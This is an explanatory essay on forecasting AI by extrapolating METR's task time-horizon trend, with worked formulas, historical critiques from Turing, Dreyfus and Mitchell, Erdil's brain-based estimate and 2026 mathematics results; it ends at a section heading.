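# Can AI's future be predicted by extrapolating current capability trends?

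## What does it mean to extrapolate an AI trend?

Extrapolating a trend means measuring a quantity over several years, finding a pattern and extending it into the future. In the most famous case in computing, Moore's law, Intel cofounder Gordon Moore saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. In AI, forecasters most often extrapolate the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. The measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the leading AI companies' models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart of these measurements with Moore's law and reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope that the line keeps rising.

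People disagree about how much can be learned from such a line, though some think it shows where AI is going. In the autumn of 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this remark and others like it, and adds that even the people who worry most about such an outcome mostly expect it in a few years rather than a few months.

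Sceptics make two objections and often mix them. The first is that nobody knows what today's AI can really do, so a trend line has no reliable starting point. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are so unlike real work that the chart tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The second is that the trend may stop, because money, chips or ideas could run short and past progress doesn't guarantee more.

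### Level, growth rate, projection and forecast

The level of AI is how capable it is at one moment on a given measure. The growth rate is how fast that level rises. When a quantity grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, the handiest way to state its growth rate is the doubling time: how long the quantity takes to double. Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks today and the doubling time is six months. The level is then two hours after six months, four hours after a year and sixteen hours after two years. As a formula, with H₀ for the level at the start, D for the doubling time and t for the time that has passed:

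H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

On an ordinary chart this curve looks almost flat for years and then shoots up, which makes it hard to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so one second, ten seconds and a hundred seconds are equally spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. The line's height at any date is the level and its slope is the growth rate, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

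A projection describes what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast says what will happen, with a probability that accounts for the chance that the trend ends. Cotra's word "naively" marks the remark as a projection. Turning it into a forecast requires judging how likely the trend is to hold for that long. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the six-month doubling breaks down within two years can accept the projection of sixteen hours and still give it no more than a 70% chance of coming true through the trend continuing.

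METR uses projections in its safety assessments. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it first checked whether the model fitted the historical trend. It then extended the trend to put an upper bound on the capabilities OpenAI might reach in the next six months, and assessed whether capabilities at that bound would make certain dangerous scenarios possible. Setting an upper bound for six months requires much weaker assumptions about the trend than making a best guess for five years.

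### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a stated success rate. A task's length is the time skilled humans take to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method.

It begins with a collection of tasks, 170 in the original version, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest about thirty hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about thirty. A computer can score every task automatically.

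Next, researchers time people doing the tasks. Kwa and colleagues gathered more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than they would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks that nobody had timed, the researchers estimated the length.

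Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, and METR marked each attempt a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's record of successes and failures. The curve gives the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes humans a time t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses two numbers for each model, β and h. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

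The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. If a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of twelve minutes, the curve predicts that it will complete five-hour tasks 20% of the time. Success declines gradually with task length, so a model with a one-hour horizon will fail at plenty of short tasks and complete some long ones.

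METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the organisation keeps its measurements, clears up several misunderstandings of the phrase "time horizon". The horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI can work on its own, and models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success across tasks of about that length, but not on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an employee who knows the code would often need much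 less time.

### From two seconds to a working week

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025 the best models had horizons of more than an hour. METR (2026) then expanded its collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of fourteen models, including most of those in the table below. The journalist Timothy B. Lee extended the series to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, with a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so that model's figure is best read as a lower bound.

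METR extended its tests again in November 2026, using much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
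|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
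| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Timothy B. Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | | Faisal |

The intervals widen as the models improve. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and by early 2026 it was running out of the hard ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the most difficult tasks, which is why its upper bound is thirteen times its lower one. The human times used in the measurement have also become less reliable. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 collection, METR had timed people on only five, and in the November collection most of the human times are estimates. The series also isn't perfectly uniform, because METR changed its tasks and software along the way. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake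 that had affected its earlier figures, including those from January.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the line than in any single point on it, because the errors in the points are largely shared. If the collection happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without changing its slope much.

The slope depends on the years included. Over the whole period from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), often quoted as "seven months". Growth has been faster recently. For models released from 2024 on, METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones, and Faisal reports 3.6 months for the November update. The recent doubling time is therefore roughly three and a half months. Press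 accounts, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), sometimes give "four months" as the finding of the original chart, but the original paper's headline figure was seven. Four months is close to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

### Capabilities indexes

The other lines in the dispute come from capabilities indexes, which combine many benchmarks into a single score, as an IQ score combines many kinds of puzzle. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A score has meaning only relative to other scores, so a forecaster who wants to know what ten more points would let an AI do has to tie the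 index to something else. The investor and author Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI puts the rise of the index at 14 points a year since late 2024, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the rule of thumb Naam cites, that is nearly three doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

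Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. This measure was behind much of the alarm of November 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and, according to Naam, estimated that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. A forum user who redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's progress as a whole sped up about twofold, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

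### One projection, worked through

Kwa and colleagues use a month of human work, 167 working hours, as a milestone. When does the trend reach it? Turning the growth formula around gives the waiting time T between a starting horizon H₀ and a target horizon H₁:

T = D × log₂(H₁/H₀)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025. Reaching 167 hours from there requires about 7.4 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 167. At seven months per doubling, that takes about 52 months, until the middle of 2029. At three and a half months per doubling, it takes about 26 months, until the spring of 2027. The gap of more than two years comes entirely from the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues, extending their own trend line, put the 167-hour milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

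Starting from a later date brings the two forecasts closer together, because an error in the doubling time adds up over fewer doublings. If the best horizon in November 2026 was a 40-hour week, only 2.1 doublings remain before it reaches 167 hours. It would get there around June 2027 at the recent rate and in early 2028 at the older one, a gap of about seven months.

All of these dates are projections, and the milestone they refer to is narrower than "AI will do a month of work" suggests. An AI with a 167-hour horizon would succeed about half the time at self-contained, checkable software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a month. If the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found still held, its 80% horizon would be between 28 and 42 hours.

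### Three doubts

People may distrust such a projection for different reasons, and evidence that settles one doubt may not affect the others.

H₀ and D do not depend on whether a language model is intelligent or, as some people hold, only reproduces patterns in text. METR counts successes and human minutes, so someone who thinks that GPT-6 Astra understands nothing could accept every row of the table.

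There is good evidence for doubting estimates of H₀, the present level. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of its own researchers' tasks that take two to four hours. On METR's tasks, models of the same generation reach that success rate on tasks that take about a week. Part of the gap probably depends on whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. But part of the gap looks like a real weakness in the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index, on work that Epoch AI needed done, and none met the standard it sets for its employees. Similarly, when METR's November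 tests required models to design new AI evaluations, a job that takes judgement and has no answer key, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Even so, an error of a factor of two in H₀ moves a projected date by only one doubling time if the growth rate is right.

The remaining doubt is whether growth will continue, which is a doubt about D in years that nobody has data for yet. A trend can slow down or speed up, as Anthropic's index seems to have done. Better measurement of today's models can't remove this doubt. METR compared different curves and found no sign of slowing in its time horizons, but it also points out that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential.

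## Does it matter whether today's AI is really intelligent?

Much of the public argument about AI is about what it is. In 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can match people at virtually any intellectual task. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports this alongside the view of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, that language models are deeply flawed imitators that people wrongly credit with human abilities.

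Most forecasts don't require us to settle whether today's AI is really intelligent, because time horizons and similar measures record only what a model gets done. Chess ratings also depend only on results, so one formula can rate both people and programs, and we can predict that a program will win without deciding whether it understands chess.

This reasoning covers less than people often want it to, and people have disagreed about its scope since the beginnings of AI.

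### Turing on what machines cannot do

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner could tell its answers from a person's. In the same paper, he collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X", where X included being friendly, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

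Turing noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, and each does one narrow job and is useless for a slightly different one, so the person concludes, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that. Turing replied that the sample was too small and too peculiar, and compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limits came from lack of storage, and until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare.

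Turing responded similarly to a famous remark by Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, had no pretensions to originate anything. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think otherwise, but that evidence didn't show that no machine could originate something.

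People still make the mistake that Turing described. When the Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, the Fields Medalist Alain Connes called them "totally inaccessible to computers". He was probably right about every computer that anyone had seen by then. But in September 2026, as The Week's *Proof* recounts, a swarm of 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in 88 hours.

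Turing's reply removes a reason for pessimism, but it doesn't justify optimism. His warning about generalizing from narrow samples also applies to extrapolating trends. Someone who has watched AI get better at software for seven years and concludes that it will get better at everything is reasoning much like Turing's English child, who decides that everybody speaks English.

### The first-step fallacy

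The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based the classic objection to AI forecasts on that weakness. His report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), reviewed the field's first decade and found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had each begun with dramatic success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. A fourth area, pattern recognition, never had easy early successes.

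Translation was the clearest case. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five American government agencies went on to spend about $16 million on machine translation. By the early 1960s Anthony Oettinger, who had built that first dictionary, thought the outlook for good automatic translation was grim. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem, explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and supposed that only a few remained, but they had solved the easy ones and the rest were very hard. In geometry, Herbert Gelernter built a program that proved school theorems. He wrote in 1960 that few experts would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did.

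Dreyfus thought such forecasts rested on a bad idea of progress. Two prominent researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal and said that AI was making some. Dreyfus answered that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. He later called this reasoning the first-step fallacy, a name he took from Bar-Hillel. In a 2012 paper he defined it as the claim that AI research has been inching along a continuum towards true AI since its first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

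Someone climbing a tree to reach the moon gets higher with every branch, so a graph of their altitude over time would look encouraging. But the tree has a top, and nothing they learn about branches will help them build a rocket. Early success is evidence of progress towards a goal only if the two lie on one continuum. Success alone cannot establish that they do, so a forecaster needs some other reason to believe it.

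Dreyfus had reasons to believe the opposite. He argued that people process information in three ways that the programs of the day could not:

- They take account of things at the edge of their attention. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn.
- They see which features of a problem are essential and which are accidental.
- They tolerate ambiguity, so they can use a word or a rule without first settling every possible case.

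A programmer who wanted a computer to do any of this had to spell out every fact and rule in advance, and in everyday life the list of facts that might matter is endless. Dreyfus therefore expected programs to do well at rote tasks and simple formal ones and to fail at understanding ordinary language. He thought anything more would require an entirely different sort of computer, for which the only existing prototype was the human brain. In *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), he put more weight on the body, arguing that people can pick out what is relevant because they have bodies and the practical skill to get around in the world. In its preface, Oettinger observed that Dreyfus took slow progress as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while others considered it normal for a hard problem, and that new evidence might one day destroy either position.

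The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the objection for neural networks, which learn from data rather than following rules written by a programmer. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists successes that people had hailed as first steps: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell identified common sense as the obstacle on the supposed continuum.

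Mitchell added that the fallacy is tempting because researchers name their benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, newspapers report that computers read better than people. But the program may only have learned statistical shortcuts, patterns in the questions that go with the right answers, in which case it will fail when the questions change. The same complaint applies to Brockman's "70 to 80%", which makes sense only if someone knows how far away the goal is and that current methods lead to it.

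Dreyfus was right that the programs of his time were not first steps toward what we have now, such as systems that translate or prove theorems. He was wrong about the limits of digital computers, because today's language models run on digital chips and translate between hundreds of languages. In partial defence, he had noticed that people learn such skills from examples rather than rules, which is roughly how the programs that replaced the rule-based ones learn.

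His comparison with alchemy fits this case better than his comparison with the tree. Alchemists failed for centuries to make gold from lead with the methods that had given them mercury, but people eventually did it using nuclear physics. Gelernter's forecast also came true by other means, more than sixty years late.

### Where the inference holds and where it fails

A trend forecast about what AI will do has a short chain of reasoning behind it:

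1. **Record.** Over several years AI has completed harder and harder tasks of a certain kind.
2. **Persistence.** Whatever has driven the rise will keep driving it for the period of the forecast.
3. So AI will complete still harder tasks of that kind.

People who want a larger conclusion, such as general intelligence or a machine that can run a company, have to add another premise:

4. **Continuum.** The larger ability rises along with performance on the measured tasks.

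Dreyfus and Mitchell dispute the continuum premise. Someone who agrees with them can still accept the conclusion about tasks like those measured, because the argument for that conclusion doesn't rely on the premise.

Skeptics could also doubt that the trend will continue. Perhaps AI completes short tasks by using shortcuts, while long ones require common sense that it lacks, in which case the trend will stall at some task length. This is the only way the question of real intelligence affects a forecast, and it does so as a prediction about behaviour that anyone can check. So far the prediction has done badly for software, where METR's time horizons have doubled about sixteen times since 2019. The idea that two-second tasks and week-long tasks lie on one continuum was an assumption in 2019, but it has now been observed for self-contained software work with checkable results.

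We can't infer anything about understanding or consciousness from capability trends, because the charts don't measure them. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated the problem in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would behave like a person but have no intelligence. If behaviour can't settle whether a machine is really intelligent, more behaviour can't either. Someone who takes this view shouldn't change their mind even if AI could complete tasks that take people a century.

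Others think behaviour can settle the question. Turing answered a critic who wanted proof that a machine felt something when it wrote a sonnet. By that standard, he said, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and people get along by the polite convention that everyone does. He thought there was something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think he had to solve the mystery before asking whether machines can think. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a recent essay in the same tradition, which argues that people infer each other's understanding from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and so should not demand more of AI. The forecast for software tasks is the same whichever side is right.

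For abilities that nobody has tested, the problem is missing data. METR's time horizons, for example, don't measure whether AI can comfort a patient or repair a roof. Someone could collect that data, but until then a forecaster has to guess how closely progress in these abilities follows progress in the measured ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against imagining AI progress as movement along a single line. They expect "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. On this view, no general quantity of intelligence raises every skill together, so superhuman coding is weak evidence about abilities that don't resemble coding.

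### Why a list of present abilities misleads

It would be just as wrong to conclude that AI will only get better at what it already does. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks this error has done more damage to forecasts. His *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) collects cases in which careful people accurately described the AI of their day and mistook the description for a forecast.

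One is a table that Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 to show managers what AI could do. The table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which by 2025 were the abilities people mostly meant by "AI". Ng also offered a rule of thumb, which Mitchell quotes: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Mitchell objects that people use a great deal of unconscious skill in that second. Still, as a rough estimate of AI's level in 2016, the rule was not far from the two seconds that METR later measured for GPT-2, though it didn't include how fast that level would rise.

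Economists made similar mistakes. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a computer can do only what a programmer can write rules for. Deep learning removed that limit within a few years. Economists next thought of AI as a "prediction machine", a view based on the systems of the 2010s that sorted and labelled data, before the arrival of models that write and draw.

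Erdil's most detailed example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages.
- Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of those, so 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks.
- On these tasks AI saves about 30% of the labour cost, and labour is about half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 15%.
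- A 15% fall in cost is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%.
- The whole economy gains 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

The arithmetic is fine, and Erdil calls the result reasonable for a technology that could be described as "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models). But the 20% reflects what AI could do at about the time of writing, the 23% reflects what was worth automating then, and the forecast keeps both fixed for ten years. If 60% of tasks were within reach and all of them were worth automating, the same calculation would give a gain of more than 10%.

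Ng, Frey and Osborne, and Acemoglu extrapolated from AI's level of ability at the time. A trend forecaster might reply that they should have extrapolated its rate of improvement too. Erdil thinks this would only partly solve the problem. Beyond a few years, he advises against relying on present abilities "or even on the present rate of change". An ability that AI lacks has no rate of change to measure. When he wrote, in March 2025, AI did so badly at remote office work and robotics that a straight line through its scores might have reached the top decades or centuries later. But scores do not rise in straight lines and can jump, as mathematics scores did when companies began letting models use more computation on each answer. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but he wants another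 method for the rest.

### Reasoning from the brain

Erdil's alternative begins with the fact that human brains exist. Whatever a brain can do, some physical system can do with a brain's resources, and those resources give a rough upper limit on what an AI would need. He lists four:

- **Computing power to run it:** about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second.
- **Computing power to train it:** about 10^24 operations, because a person lives for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30.
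- **A learning method:** something much smaller than 100 megabytes, which is a limit that the size of the human genome sets. Finding it should take much less than 10^45 operations, a ceiling on the useful computation that evolution could have done.
- **Data:** as much as a person takes in while growing up.

AI companies already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find one, so Erdil treats every power of ten between what the field has already used (somewhere from 10^26 to 10^30) and 10^45 as equally likely. He expects cumulative computation to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, or three powers of ten. There are fifteen powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, so the chance of finding the method by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this in case the model is wrong and gets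 a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is higher, perhaps much higher, because a company can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

This is a better reply to Dreyfus than a trend line, because Erdil only has to assume that machines can somehow reach human abilities, not that today's programs are progressing toward them. Dreyfus agreed that one could in principle build an artificial agent out of parts sufficiently like ours.

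The 10% deserves little trust. Spreading the probability evenly over powers of ten is a convention for expressing ignorance, and if the search starts from 10^26, the 20% falls to 16%. The method also still depends on a trend, because the thousandfold growth in computation is an extrapolation. Erdil extrapolates what people spend on AI instead of what it can do. A follower of Dreyfus would also point out that a child's data come from moving around and handling things, and it isn't obvious that any amount of text can replace that.

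The method is more useful for predicting the order in which abilities arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that adult reasoning is easy for computers, while a one-year-old's perception and movement are hard. Seeing and walking have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, far longer than abstract thought. Erdil concluded that AI should reach human level earliest at tasks for which people have no especially efficient method, such as scientific reasoning. Acemoglu's source for the 20% had treated scientific skill as a reason to expect a job to be less affected by language models.

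### The critics and the proofs of 2026

The events of 2026 favour Erdil's ordering. In mid-2025, according to Fortune (2026), AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry. A result on the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

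Expert judgement about what AI could not do lagged far behind what it could do. Schneier's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in August, when Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis was still unfinished. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. METR's chart could not have predicted the date either, because an unsolved problem has no human completion time to plot.

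Alpöge's proof also shows that someone can produce a proof without fully understanding it. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisation that develops Lean ran the check and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the lines. Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand the parts that Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes his warning that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". A check that everyone accepts could settle whether AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no such check exists for whether Claude understands number theory.

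Some mathematicians care more about the second question. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer that. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a feat of helicopter technology that has nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison is fair, but unlike the man in Dreyfus's comparison, who climbs a tree and never reaches the moon, the helicopter does reach its destination. People who asked whether AI would achieve such a result now have their answer, whatever they think of the method.

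The critics' case looks stronger on breadth. In May 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview had appeared on METR's chart, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers software tasks, not general intelligence, and that a 50% success rate is little evidence of reliability. He wrote that the chart gives no reason to think Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He also credited much of the recent progress to conventional software attached to the models, such as programs that run and check code. A forecaster who counts what the whole system does can accept this last point, since it concerns how the systems work.

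In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and two co-authors use a 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. This definition describes behaviour, not inner understanding, so one could in principle measure intelligence and plot a trend. Marcus objects that METR has plotted only a narrow part of it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar complaint two days after the Riemann announcement, when Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun asked why, in that case, no car could drive itself everywhere, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and why no robot could match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also gives some of the replies. One user said that the 17-year-old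 had had 17 years of training, another that self-driving cars were already carrying paying customers, and a third that LeCun sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". LeCun's argument is a good one against calling today's AI superintelligent, but it has no bearing on forecasts for mathematics or software. As a forecast for robots, it would repeat the mistake that Turing described. Moravec's observation would also lead one to expect AI to be better at proofs than at controlling robots.

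The disagreement most relevant to forecasting is about which other kinds of work the methods behind the proofs will succeed at. Marcus expected them to work best on code and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, and results in 2026 have matched his prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about dangerous AI, nearly agrees about the scope but draws the opposite conclusion. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Understanding AI considers it possible that models will keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on how much valuable work can be definitively tested. There is no such test for designing AI evaluations,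 which may be why models did so badly at it in METR's November tests.

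## Does it matter if today's AI is measured badly?

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the trend in AI capability is so steep that if every measurement were off by a factor of ten, the date an ability arrives would shift by only about two years. This addresses a common reason for distrusting AI forecasts, which is that benchmarks may overstate what models can do, and an AI with excellent test scores may still do poorly at real work.

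A tenfold measurement error shifts the forecast by only two years, even though tenfold is the difference between an afternoon's work and a working week. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on two conditions, and critics have challenged both.

### Why a tenfold error costs about two years

Suppose that the measured time horizon is H₀ but the true one is k times shorter, H₀/k. If the measurement were right, the waiting time until the horizon reaches a target H₁ would be D × log₂(H₁/H₀), where D is the doubling time. Putting H₀/k in place of H₀ gives:

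T = D × log₂(k × H₁/H₀) = D × log₂(H₁/H₀) + D × log₂(k)

The first term on the right is the old waiting time, so the second is the delay:

delay = D × log₂(k)

A tenfold error in measuring today's AI is about 3.3 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR found, that shifts a forecast by 23 months, which is METR's "around 2 years". At the faster pace of recent years, the same error shifts it by half as much.

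| Measured level is too high by a factor of | Delay if the doubling time is 7 months | Delay if it is 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 23 months |

The target H₁ has dropped out of the delay. A tenfold error postpones a one-week horizon and a one-year horizon by the same amount.

A two-year shift barely affects a plan for 2045. But in some of the projections that alarmed people in the autumn of 2026, superintelligence arrived within a year, and a tenfold error would roughly double that wait even at the faster pace.

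The derivation uses the same k today and on the day AI reaches the target, so it holds only if the error is a constant factor. It also assumes that D is right.

### Errors in the growth rate

An error in D behaves differently from an error in the level, because it gets worse the further ahead one looks. If a forecaster uses a doubling time D and the true one is D′, the projected horizon after t months is too long by a factor of:

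2^(t/D − t/D′)

If a forecaster assumes a doubling time of 3.5 months when the true figure is seven, the projection will be 3.3 times too long after one year, 11 times after two, 35 times after three and 380 times after five. This mistake distorts a two-year forecast about as much as a tenfold error in today's level, and a five-year forecast far more.

Estimates of the growth rate vary by at least this much. In March 2025 METR was fairly confident that the horizon was doubling between one and four times a year. Over two years, the low end makes the horizon four times as long and the high end 256 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR updated its figures in January 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

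A forecaster with a limited budget for better measurement should therefore spend it on measuring the slope. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's paper, writes in METR's January 2026 list of the method's limitations that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope comes out much the same.

### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

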